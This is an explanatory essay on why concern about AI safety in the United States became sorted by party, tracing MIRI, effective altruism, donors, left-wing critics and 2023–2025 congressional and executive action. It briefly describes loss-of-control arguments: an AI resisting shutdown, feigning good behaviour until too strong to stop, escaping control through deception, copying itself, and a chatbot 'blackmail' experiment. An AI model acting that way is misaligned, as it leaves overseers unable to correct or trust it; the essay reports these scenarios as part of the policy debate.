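# Party politics and AI safety in the United States: why concern divided by party and where it crosses party lines

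## What does it mean for concern about AI to be sorted by party?

AI safety is the research and policy movement concerned with severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including the possibility that people lose control of it. The movement began with a few researchers, technologists and philanthropists. Many Americans came to associate it with the political left, though part of the right has since taken up the movement's argument. By 2026, members of Congress were divided over AI largely by party, while Democratic and Republican voters remained much closer in their views.

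### Loss of control and alignment

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against their wishes. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Nobody has fully solved alignment, which is the usual reason people give for fearing loss of control.

Companies are building AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, write software and use the internet. Developers train these systems by rewarding behaviour that scores well, rather than writing their goals line by line, and then test how they behave. Passing the tests is weak evidence about a system's goals, because a system that has learned to score well will pass whether or not it would behave the same way elsewhere. Competing firms and governments have reasons to deploy these systems before anyone knows what their goals are. If a very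 capable system had the wrong goal, it might act to prevent a shutdown, because being shut down would stop it from reaching that goal.

A sceptic can reject any step of the argument: the systems may never become capable enough, engineers may learn to check goals directly, or buyers may refuse products that misbehave. None of these disagreements is about taxes, abortion or the size of government. But proposed remedies such as mandatory testing and limits on what companies may build do raise a long-standing dispute between the American parties over how far government should regulate business.

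Much criticism of AI has nothing to do with loss of control. Biased hiring software, lost privacy and lost jobs are present or near-term harms, and none of them requires superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that he worried about concentrated wealth, the cost of data centres and chatbots that say dangerous things to children. A politician can campaign hard on all of these issues without ever considering loss of control. Support for fast development is separate from both kinds of concern. Representative Tom McClintock, a California Republican, expects a leap in the quality of life and wants as little government involvement as possible, while Andy Barr of Kentucky stresses competition with China. Someone who holds these views may well agree that AI is powerful but think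 that coming second is more dangerous than developing it quickly.

Poll questions tend to be about "AI" or "regulation" in general, so a party gap in the answers may have little to do with AI safety as defined here.

### Sorting and polarisation

Partisan sorting means that a view comes to line up with party membership, while polarisation means that opinions move towards opposite extremes. Either can happen without the other.

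Take 100 invented voters, 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans, and ask each whether the government should restrain the most powerful AI systems.

| | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | All voters in favour | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 25 of 50 (50%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 50 of 100 | 0 points |
| After | 35 of 50 (70%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 50 of 100 | 40 points |

The gap between the parties has grown from zero to 40 points, but the country as a whole still splits 50 to 50, so a poll that reported only the total would show no change.

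Now suppose voters can also answer "unsure". In each party, 10 are strongly in favour, 30 are unsure and 10 are strongly against. Later everyone makes up their mind, and each party has 25 voters strongly in favour and 25 strongly against. Opinion has polarised completely, but the party gap is still zero.

In *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, Fiorina draws the same distinction with his own invented electorate, then applies it to the United States. He finds both polarisation and sorting in Congress, but among the public he finds little polarisation since the 1970s and a great deal of sorting. Other scholars disagree, and Mason (2015) describes a profession divided over whether polarisation exists at all. She argues that sorting is enough to make politics bitter, because once party and ideology line up, people become angrier at the other side than their opinions on issues can explain. If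 she is right, a party gap over AI could do damage even if most voters held mild views about it.

The 40-point gap in the table could have arisen in more than one way. Ten Democrats may have started to favour restraint while ten Republicans stopped favouring it. Or ten Republicans who favoured restraint may have become Democrats while ten Democrats who opposed it became Republicans, without anyone changing their mind about AI. Over decades, younger voters with more consistent views can also replace older ones. Most of the evidence Fiorina cites suggests that people change their opinions and keep their party, although he notes one study of abortion that found the reverse.

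### How opinion follows leaders

An elite cue is a signal from a party's leaders or media that shows supporters what people like them think about an issue. Few voters have time to study AI policy, but most know which politicians they trust.

The best-known account of how cues work is the Receive-Accept-Sample model, from the political scientist John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. In this model, people who follow politics closely receive more political messages. People resist a message that clashes with their leanings only if they know enough to notice the clash, as the teaching summary *John Zaller's RAS Model* explains. They answer pollsters with whatever comes to mind most readily, because in Zaller's view people seldom hold fixed positions.

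It follows that when all leaders send the same message, attentive people in both parties should shift their views in the same direction, and when leaders divide, attentive partisans should diverge first. Zaller's main case was the Vietnam War. Between 1964 and 1966, moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war because the pro-war message was still stronger, while highly informed liberals had already picked up the new anti-war message and turned against the war. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, gives a simpler example. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the budget deficit very important in 2007, when George W. Bush was running one, but Republicans were more likely to do so in 2011, when Barack Obama was. The reversal was largest among the best informed. Zaller concedes that these figures contain no direct evidence that leaders caused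 the change, but it is hard to see what else would have.

AI seems to fit this model well. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States, Germany and Italy how chatbots such as ChatGPT work, and only 24% of the comparison group chose the right answer from three options. People who know this little will rarely notice whether a warning about alignment supports or conflicts with their politics. Zaller's model therefore predicts that people in both parties will be similarly worried, and hold those views loosely, as long as party leaders are quiet or agree. Once leaders disagree, a gap should open first among the people who follow politics most closely and reach everyone else later, if at all.

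Scholars had long believed that campaigns "prime" voters, meaning that they raise the weight voters give to an issue when judging a candidate. Gabriel Lenz's *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming* (2009) re-examined four supposed cases of priming, using surveys that interviewed the same people repeatedly. Lenz proposed instead that voters learn where their preferred politician stands and then adopt that position. Zaller regards Lenz's 2012 book, *Follow the Leader?*, as perhaps the strongest evidence yet that presidents can change their supporters' minds on major issues. Lenz also found that partisans, in Zaller's summary, "parrot the party line, but do not vote it", which makes polls harder to interpret.

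For AI, this means that a president who took a clear position could quickly change what his party's voters tell pollsters, without anyone having weighed the arguments. But those new opinions might have little effect on how they vote, so a Republican senator who broke with the president over AI might have less to fear from voters than one would expect from the polls. The point about the senator is an extrapolation, and Zaller warns that Lenz's result rests on a few cases over short periods.

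Levendusky, in *The Partisan Sort*, explains the slower change across whole electorates. As party leaders moved apart, voters could more easily see what each party stood for and sorted themselves accordingly, mostly without becoming more extreme. In his survey data, people who recognised the differences between party leaders were more likely to sort, even after he allowed for education. Of those who sorted between 1994 and 1996, 75% did so by changing their ideology. His account implies that voters should not sort much on AI if both parties contain prominent people on each side of the question. If the parties' positions become clear, voters should sort, but the total number of worried people need not change.

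Party cues may have weaker effects than these accounts imply. Most experiments on cues use invented statements. *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues* (Skytte 2025) tested cues in real news coverage, which usually carries more information about the policy, and found that most people barely changed their views. *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (Guisinger and Saunders 2016) found that on some international issues any expert can move opinion, even one from the other party, while on others only partisan messages do. Nobody knows yet which kind of issue AI is. People who care a great deal about an issue sometimes leave their party rather than change their opinion, as some well-informed voters did over abortion.

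Settled opinions also resist cues better than unsettled ones. *Priming Predispositions and Changing Policy Positions*, a 2014 article, proposes that when a question people have not settled suddenly gets more attention, they change their opinions to fit their existing leanings. Opinion on AI was still unsettled in late 2024, when Battiston and colleagues ran an experiment with 11,418 people. Some participants saw a statement by an invented politician with no stated party. A gloomy statement about AI and jobs raised demand for government action by 6.7 points, and a hopeful one lowered it by 2.6. The hopeful statement moved pessimists most and the gloomy one moved optimists most, so without a party label, opinions converged. The statements were about the economy, though, and arguments about loss of control may work differently.

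A message can become less persuasive when people associate the messenger with the other party. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT. Telling people beforehand that the chatbot was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive. In experiments on an invented trade agreement, Ma and Miles (2025) found that support fell when people heard that their own party opposed it, and also when they heard that the other party backed it. Democratic support for AI safety could therefore reduce Republican support even before any Republican leader had spoken against it.

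### Where the cues come from

By 2012, Zaller was arguing that interest groups and activists start most new party disputes by fighting for a place in the coalitions that choose a party's candidates. Feminists did this in the Democratic Party from the 1970s, and religious conservatives did it in the Republican Party from the 1980s. He had abandoned the view in his 1992 book that new policies come from scientific experts and that party leaders then pass them on to the public. The revision matters for the AI safety movement, which began as an argument among experts, because being right or widely respected does not by itself win a place in a party.

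Early on, AI had no fixed place in party politics. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied AI laws that American states passed between 2019 and 2022 and surveyed 129 state legislators. They attribute the early cooperation between parties to the lack of party cues, fixed coalitions and agreed definitions of the problem. They name four things that can end it: competing definitions of the problem, the choice of policy tool, the groups involved, and the policy area the issue falls under. For instance, a bill on algorithms in insurance pricing can pass if it is treated as consumer protection, or stall if it becomes a fight about race. Only about 2% of the legislators invited to take the survey responded, so the case studies are stronger evidence.

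It is a mistake to speak of "Republicans" or "Democrats" on AI without saying which ones, because voters, elected officials, activists and donors can hold quite different positions and sort by party at different speeds. Fiorina's abortion figures show how large the differences can get. Delegates to the party conventions had begun to diverge before 1973, when the Supreme Court made abortion legal nationwide, but ordinary partisans took nearly two decades to follow. Even after that, when a survey asked about six circumstances in which abortion might be legal, the average Democrat accepted about 4.5 and the average Republican about 3.5. Fiorina infers from the party platforms that most Democratic delegates would have accepted all six and most Republican delegates none. Donors and campaign workers had also sorted more than even strongly committed voters.

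AI shows a similar pattern at an earlier stage. In 2026, Anusha Mathur of NOTUS classified 256 members of Congress by their bills and public statements. She rated nearly 70% of the Republicans as generally positive about AI and nearly 60% of the Democrats as generally critical. She acknowledges that her categories were subjective, and she moved about a dozen Democrats from "critical" to "mixed" after hearing from members' offices. Voters looked less divided. Mathur notes that both Republicans and Democrats mostly oppose data centres in their own areas. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, in the Cobb County Courier, reports political scientists' finding that most Americans view AI with fear and want it regulated, a sentiment they call bipartisan.

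A cause is left-coded when people see it as belonging to the left, regardless of how voters' opinions divide. It can be left-coded among activists and donors, because most of the people who fund and staff it lean left, while voters of both parties support it about equally. Outsiders easily miss this difference. The Pennsylvania Gazette reports that Levendusky and Neil Malhotra found that people think the public is more divided by party than it is, and also exaggerate how uniform their own party is. A Republican official who has met only left-leaning advocates of AI safety may conclude that his voters would reject it. If he says so publicly, his statement becomes a cue for them. Zaller argues in later work that politicians often follow what they expect voters to think by the next election, so a cue can also start as a guess about the public.

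Whether the parties appear divided also depends on the survey question. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, a 2025 paper based on surveys from 2022 and 2023, found that Democratic and Republican officials agreed more about the effects AI would have than about what government should do about it. The Pew Research Center (2025) found the same pattern among the public, where Democrats and Republicans were equally concerned about AI but differed on regulation. Concern about AI can therefore remain similar across parties even when support for a particular law quickly divides along party lines.

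### Why the evidence is American

Nearly all of this research, and nearly all of the party conflict over AI safety, comes from the United States, so the pattern may not apply in other countries. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and found that left-right ideology did not shape preferences on AI regulation. But Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, reports on a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians in which beliefs about AI's economic effects lined up with political leanings. The two results are compatible. The seven-country figure pools very different party systems, which could hide an American pattern, and ideology is not the same as party.

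American electoral rules favour two large parties, because each district elects only the candidate with the most votes. Political scientists once thought that such parties had to stay broad and overlap to win. Fiorina argues that they no longer do, and that neither now represents voters in the middle. Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman (2025), in *The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization*, argue that committed partisans have moved apart across whole programmes rather than issue by issue. When only one party adopts a new issue, voters who care about it must therefore accept the rest of that party's programme to vote for it. In Germany, voters who want strict rules for online platforms can vote for the Greens, one of several parties in parliament. But if only Democrats take up AI safety, an American conservative who fears losing control of AI would have to accept the Democratic positions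 on abortion, guns and taxes to vote for it.

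## How did fear of losing control of AI come to be seen as an effective-altruist cause?

A small group brought the fear of losing control of AI from internet forums to Congress in a little over twenty years. Many of its earliest members were libertarians, and effective altruism did not exist when they began. The left-wing label came later, with the people who joined the cause and the donors who funded it, and many people on the left rejected it.

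### Transhumanists and libertarians

In 2000 Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky was a self-taught writer of about 20. The founders belonged to a circle of transhumanists, who hope that technology will free people from ageing and other biological limits. At first the institute wanted to hasten the "singularity", the point at which AI smarter than people starts to improve itself. Its early projects included Flare, a programming language to help build a superhuman AI, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

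Yudkowsky then changed his mind and concluded that a more intelligent mind would not be kinder unless somebody worked out how to make it so. *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) describes his shift from wanting to hasten the singularity to expecting disaster from it.

Between 2004 and 2009 the institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, started an annual conference called the Singularity Summit and won over Peter Thiel, a libertarian investor who co-founded PayPal and later became an important Republican donor. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated in April 2026, lists $1,627,000 from his foundation. The circle that warned about advanced AI also helped to get it built, as Yudkowsky helped connect Thiel with the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory.

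Yudkowsky's essays drew readers to LessWrong, a discussion site that opened in 2009. *Survey Results* reports that, of the 138 readers who gave a usable answer about politics that year, 45% were libertarian, 38% liberal, 12% socialist and 4% conservative. *2011 Survey Results*, which covers 1,090 respondents, shows liberals (34.5%) narrowly ahead of libertarians (32.3%), with the socialist share more than doubled to 26.6%. One reader who analyzed the 2011 data found that long-standing members were more likely to be libertarian. He guessed that this was because LessWrong had grown out of a fairly libertarian blog and had since attracted more people from outside the United States. The respondents were volunteers on one website, so the exact shares mean little. But both surveys found hardly any conservatives, which suggests that libertarians were the early movement's link to the right. LessWrong's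 readers also disagreed about AI. In 2011, only 16.5% picked it as the catastrophe they feared most, slightly fewer than picked an engineered pandemic.

Thiel, one of the cause's first large donors, was still friendly in 2013, when he spoke at the first Effective Altruism Summit, according to *Thiel on AI and Racing with China*. In a talk in early 2023, he said that when he got back in touch with the institute's circle around 2015, it no longer seemed to be pushing AI forward and had gone from transhumanism to something Luddite. He became one of the cause's harshest critics on the right, and has since said that the Antichrist would probably present himself as a great humanitarian and an effective altruist. According to *EA as Antichrist*, he means this literally: he expects the Antichrist to promise safety and deliver a stagnant world state, and he regards AI as the only promising way out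 of stagnation.

### How effective altruism adopted the cause

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford and another transhumanist, gave the argument an academic form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that one that understood its situation might behave well to avoid being switched off until it was too strong to stop. LessWrong readers already knew much of this, but a book from a university press reached people who would never have read the site. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Donations to MIRI and similar groups rose over the next two years.

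Effective altruism also started in Oxford. The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded it (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*), and Ord worked at Bostrom's institute. Early on, the movement recommended things like mosquito nets, which save lives cheaply. Some members then adopted longtermism, the view that people should weigh effects on the far future very heavily when deciding what to do now.

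Effective altruists got from malaria nets to AI by multiplying the number of people who might live in the future by the reduction in the chance of extinction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives, and that a $100 million research programme lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. On average the programme saves a million lives at $100 each, while the best malaria charities need several thousand dollars to save one.

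Müller and Spielkamp criticize each part of this calculation in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. They argue that the probability comes from expert opinion, not from counting how often something has happened, and that including the enormous number of future people makes even a speculative risk outweigh any present wrong, including human rights violations. They also say that slower routes to disaster, such as the erosion of democracy, tend to be left out because they are harder to model. These objections seriously weaken arguments that rest on tiny probabilities. They have much less force against someone who thinks AI has a several percent chance of killing everyone now alive, because that person doesn't need to count future generations. The dispute therefore depends more on how likely the disaster is than on longtermism.

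Effective altruists gradually came to see AI as a priority. Global health and poverty dominated the early surveys of their priorities, from 2015 on, according to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* *EA Survey* (Jamie E and Moss, 2024) reports that by 2022 AI risk and global poverty were the two highest-rated causes.

The movement's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, was hesitant too. It grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and is funded by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy, asking MIRI's staff whether their research was likely to have any direct effect on how AI turned out, and whether they were trying to reach the right people. In 2016 Open Philanthropy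 gave MIRI $500,000 but recorded strong reservations about its research. Its grants to MIRI have since reached a total of $15.9 million, nearly ten times what Thiel's foundation gave.

### What effective altruists' politics explain

Effective altruists who answer surveys lean heavily left. *EA Survey 2022*, by Sleegers and Moss, had 3,567 respondents, of whom 76.6% leaned left and 2.9% leaned right. In the 2024 round, with 2,078 respondents, 70% leaned left, 4.5% leaned right and 7.3% were libertarian. Nobody has a full list of effective altruists to check these samples against, but sampling error could not plausibly produce the 2022 ratio of 26 to 1 if the movement were politically balanced.

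The reasons for the skew are less clear. Some readers of the 2022 results suggested that effective altruism's universal morality puts off conservatives, who give more weight to family and nation. One commenter doubted that this explanation could apply to AI safety, since a disaster would kill a conservative's family and countrymen along with everyone else. Another reader thought that the label "left" mostly identified people as educated city professionals, whose actual politics were technocratic and fairly friendly to markets. Moss pointed out that about twice as many Democrats as Republicans had heard of the movement.

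The skew explains part of the left-wing label. AI safety groups recruited heavily from effective altruism, so a Republican official who met their advocates was probably meeting people well to his left. But the surveys cover many countries and many people who do not work on AI, and few voters have seen them. The donors were far more visible. Moskovitz was one of the largest Democratic donors in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave about $40 million in the 2022 elections, and the gifts on public record went mostly to Democrats. He later claimed to have given Republicans about as much in secret, but even if that is true, the secret gifts did not improve the cause's reputation among Republicans.

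### The money and who counted it

Bankman-Fried set up a charity, the FTX Future Fund, in early 2022. By September it had reported on its website about $160 million in grants and investments for work on AI, pandemics and other causes. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted him of stealing as much as $10 billion from his customers. Critics of effective altruism could now connect it with one of the largest frauds in American history. However, MIRI, the oldest AI safety group, reports receiving only $132,226 from his trading firm, Alameda Research.

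Estimates of the total depend on what they include. Some cover one recipient, while others cover everything a group of donors spent on preventing AI catastrophes. Roytburg reports the broadest estimate, which comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher of technology culture who maps what she calls the AI existential risk ecosystem. The figures for Washington and Berkeley come from *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a Politico report from the end of 2023.

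| Donor | Recipient or purpose | Sum | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiel Foundation | MIRI | $1.63 million | MIRI |
| Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer | MIRI | $1.63 million | MIRI |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn largely finances | MIRI | $3.4 million | MIRI |
| Open Philanthropy | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley, from 2016 | $16.5 million | *DC vs. Silicon Valley* |
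| Open Philanthropy | RAND, a policy think tank, for AI and biosecurity in 2023 | More than $15 million | *DC vs. Silicon Valley* |
| Open Philanthropy | AI safety research | $336 million | A 2023 count on LessWrong, which Müller and Spielkamp cite |
| Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin | Studying or reducing existential risk from AI | More than $1 billion | Weiss-Blatt, as Roytburg reports |

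Weiss-Blatt names Open Philanthropy as by far the largest donor. She concludes that the hundreds of groups on her map are an inflated, top-down network, not a grassroots movement. However, her $1 billion figure includes technical research, most of which was never going to persuade voters. Open Philanthropy replied that it supports thoughtful, nonpartisan work, that much of its work focuses on science and technology because they have greatly improved people's lives, and that leaders across the political spectrum share its view of AI's risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the network is more fragmented and less sinister than its critics claim, and that rich people's concern about a risk does not make it less serious.

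Rich donors built most of the field, and a field with a few large funders can drift towards what those funders believe. That is a reason to check the field's arguments carefully, but it cannot settle whether they are right.

### Fellows in Congress

Open Philanthropy's spending drew attention in Washington in 2023. The organization had been paying for technology fellows, who have technical training and spend a year or more working in government. In 2022, one joined the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat. The next year, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer chose Heinrich and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, to lead the Senate's work on AI with him. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy funded staff in all three senators' offices. It also reported that RAND had played a crucial part in drafting President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI.

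One biosecurity researcher called this "an epic infiltration". Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, told Politico that technologists who disagreed with the network had no comparable money or organisations. An anonymous researcher said that Congress was absorbing the idea of extinction through repetition, without first asking whether the risk existed. Other critics suspected self-interest because the donors had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, and licensing rules for powerful models could protect both companies from smaller competitors.

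Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, answered that funding work on catastrophes did not mean dismissing other research. He said people had also called his organisation's pandemic work speculative until Covid arrived. He accepted that experts disagree about AI but wanted them to weigh the arguments. Samuel Hammond, of the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, said that the effective altruists were sincere and deserved credit for seeing the issue coming nearly ten years early. He in turn called the movement's critics "an ecosystem of astroturfed activists" and said that billions of dollars had gone into "woke" politics over three years.

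Politico's reporting is good evidence that the network had unusual access, but much weaker evidence that the access changed anyone's mind. Several of the harshest claims came from people who withheld their names for fear of losing their funding. The report also includes some evidence against such influence. In November 2023 Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, pressed Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, to restrict the release of open-source models. He would not commit himself, and minutes later he told Politico that he was unsure the threat was as large as her institute believed.

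The reporting also gives reason to doubt the network's left-wing label. Two of Schumer's three partners were Republicans, so the network had put staff in Republican offices as well. Most of the complaints about it in Washington came from people who thought it was not left-wing enough.

### Critics on the left

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, was among the first to describe fear of losing control of AI as an effective-altruist cause. She argued in *Wired* in late 2022 that effective-altruist money was steering AI research towards imagined future machines and away from the people existing systems already harm. She and Émile Torres, a philosopher who had left effective altruism, later traced both the hope for superintelligence and the fear of it to a single family of ideas, including transhumanism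 and longtermism, which they linked to the eugenics movement. If they are right, the people racing to build superintelligence and the people trying to stop them belong to the same camp, and the left has no reason to join either group.

Another critic, Deborah Raji, studies how AI harms marginalised communities. She was angry about a study suggesting that chatbots could help people make biological weapons, because she thought anyone could find the same information through Google. Her objection concerned the models of 2023 and has to be reassessed as models improve. Roel Dobbe, who works on the safety of engineered systems, had stopped calling his own field "AI safety" because, he said, "it's a tainted word now".

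Some Democrats in Congress shared these doubts. Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey said he was concerned about existential risks, but added that Americans did not realise AI was already sorting their job applications. He also said that the technology world does not often select for America's diversity. Politico found that Black lawmakers in particular were wary of a movement whose members were mostly white and privileged. Lieu wondered why the groups that lobbied him about extinction never asked him to regulate facial recognition.

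It is hard to show whether talk of extinction keeps Congress from acting on other harms. Lieu's observation shows that the safety groups had different priorities from his, which they would not deny, but it doesn't show that Congress would otherwise have acted on facial recognition. Congress had passed no general law on biased algorithms before the fellows arrived. The critics have a stronger case about money and attention, since a think tank that hires people to study engineered pandemics may well have fewer left to study discrimination.

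By the end of 2023, the left and the right therefore disagreed about whether the movement was left-wing. Many conservatives saw it as a project of Democratic donors, while critics on the left saw it as a project of Silicon Valley billionaires that ignored race, labour and corporate power. Conservatives also disagreed among themselves. Zach Graves, who ran the think tank where Hammond worked, told Politico that the movement's interest in the far future led people down strange philosophical rabbit holes.

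### Did donors manufacture public distrust?

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, drew on Weiss-Blatt's research and went further, arguing on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI with propaganda money. He cited as evidence a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

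That comparison is weak. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 published the same two figures alongside 40% for Canada and 36% for the Netherlands. Donations to Washington think tanks can hardly explain why the Dutch distrust AI slightly more than Americans do. China and the United States also differ in many other ways, including how freely people can criticise a technology their government promotes.

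The timing is a bigger problem for Sacks. In 2015, a year before Open Philanthropy made its $500,000 grant to MIRI, a Monmouth University poll found that 44% of Americans were at least somewhat worried that intelligent machines could threaten the human race. The figure was 55% by January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out and two months before the Future of Life Institute published its open letter calling for a pause in AI development. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose most sharply between 2022 and 2023.

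The donors spent a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions and only recently turned to the public, according to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, an April 2026 report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Future of Life Institute began funding online creators in 2025 and planned to spend $100,000 a month. Sacks is right that these efforts exist, and some of them are crude. One video about an experiment with a chatbot flopped until its maker replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", after which it drew 10 million views.

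The public's worries also don't fit his theory. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who promote AI safety, found that the public ranks extinction lowest among its concerns about AI, behind lost jobs and damage to human relationships. Seismic would presumably have preferred the opposite result. If the donors had manufactured the public's fears, extinction would probably rank near the top.

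A narrower version of the claim, that the donors added to a fear that was already growing, could still be true. The open letters of 2023 got enormous coverage, and the network helped fund some of the organisations behind them, but nobody has measured how much this added to the fear. The campaigns for a mass audience allow a better test than the one Sacks chose. If fear of extinction rises from the bottom of the public's list of worries after 2025 while worries about jobs stay where they are, the donors will be partly responsible.

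## How did party lines over AI safety form between 2023 and early 2025?

In 2023, Republicans and Democrats in Congress questioned the same witnesses about AI, and a few members of both parties wanted the same law. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance, a Republican, mocked the phrase "AI safety" in front of world leaders. The arguments that people could lose control of AI had hardly changed, but politicians had tied them to older fights over race, censorship and Joe Biden's record.

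### Agreement in 2023

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should license the most capable AI models. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Hawley asked whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atomic bomb. Another Republican, John Kennedy of Louisiana, asked Altman if he would be qualified to run an agency that issued the licenses.

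Two weeks later Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. They said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. In July Blumenthal and Hawley heard from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading computer scientists who fear that people will lose control of AI.

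On 8 September, the two senators published a framework for an AI law. Its main proposal was a licensing system under an independent oversight body (Inside Privacy, 2023). The body could audit companies, and people could sue a company whose AI invaded their privacy or violated their civil rights, according to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*. The senators also wanted to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230, the law that shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists national security and the protection of children among the framework's other aims.

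The senators' proposal already combined several issues, with something for each party. Hawley had spent years attacking Section 230, and Democrats had long wanted stronger civil rights protection against algorithms. Blumenthal hoped for a detailed bill by the end of the year, but the senators did not introduce a bill on advanced AI until 2025. Among other things, they had not settled how a licence would work for open-source models, which anyone can copy and change, a problem raised on JD Supra at the time.

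The House took longer to organise. Nancy Pelosi, the outgoing Speaker, had told Seth Magaziner, a new Democratic member from Rhode Island, that AI was the most important issue Congress would face. In early 2024 the leaders of both parties appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats. That December it released a 253-page report with 85 recommendations, by NOTUS's count. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, remembers that all 24 members co-sponsored them and that it was "a really fun experience".

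The report came out with only a few legislative days left in the year. NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations* reported that Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who co-chaired the task force, did not yet know whether the task force would continue. Party leaders had picked its 24 members, so the members' agreement is weak evidence about how the other 411 representatives would have voted.

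### Biden's executive order

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI (*Executive Order 14110*, Federal Register, 2023). He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. The order required companies building the most powerful models to tell the government about their training plans and how they protected the finished models from theft. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system do something dangerous.

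The reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any known model had used at the time. Owners of computing clusters also had to report if a cluster could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the threshold for models in about eleven and a half days.

Biden's order described loss of control without using the term. It listed three examples of dangerous abilities that would bring a model under the rules: helping amateurs make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. Companies also had to report any tests of whether a model could copy itself. But the order did not require a licence or let any official stop a release, and it was much milder than what Hawley had proposed seven weeks before.

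The order also covered many other subjects. One of its eight principles committed the government to "advancing equity and civil rights" through AI policy and cited Biden's earlier order on racial equity. Defense One (2024) reported that agencies then wrote safeguards for the government's own use of AI in areas such as benefits, and a rule against discrimination in health programmes. The reporting duty did not depend on any of this, and Biden could have put it in a separate order. Because he issued a single order, a politician who promised to scrap it for its racial politics was also promising to scrap the only federal rule that dealt with loss of control.

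Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, blames Biden's executive order for the split. In *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*, he argues that Biden should have worked with Congress first, and that acting alone "quickly politicized this issue" and derailed growing momentum for a law. The order did give Republicans something to campaign against. But his claim about momentum is harder to accept, because House leaders appointed their AI task force nearly four months after Biden signed the order, and in April 2024 two Republican senators, Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, joined a Democrat and an independent in proposing federal oversight of extreme AI risks. Magaziner dates the split later and blames Donald Trump. He told NOTUS that Trump's hands-off approach at the start of his second term "really set things back in Congress".

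### Censorship and the Republican platform

At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, Trump promised to cancel Biden's order and "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens" (The Washington Times, 2024). Many Republicans already believed that officials and technology companies had suppressed conservative opinions on social media, particularly about Covid and the 2020 election. The companies call the staff who remove posts "trust and safety" teams, so a conservative who had followed those disputes could easily take "AI safety" to mean more suppression of conservative opinions.

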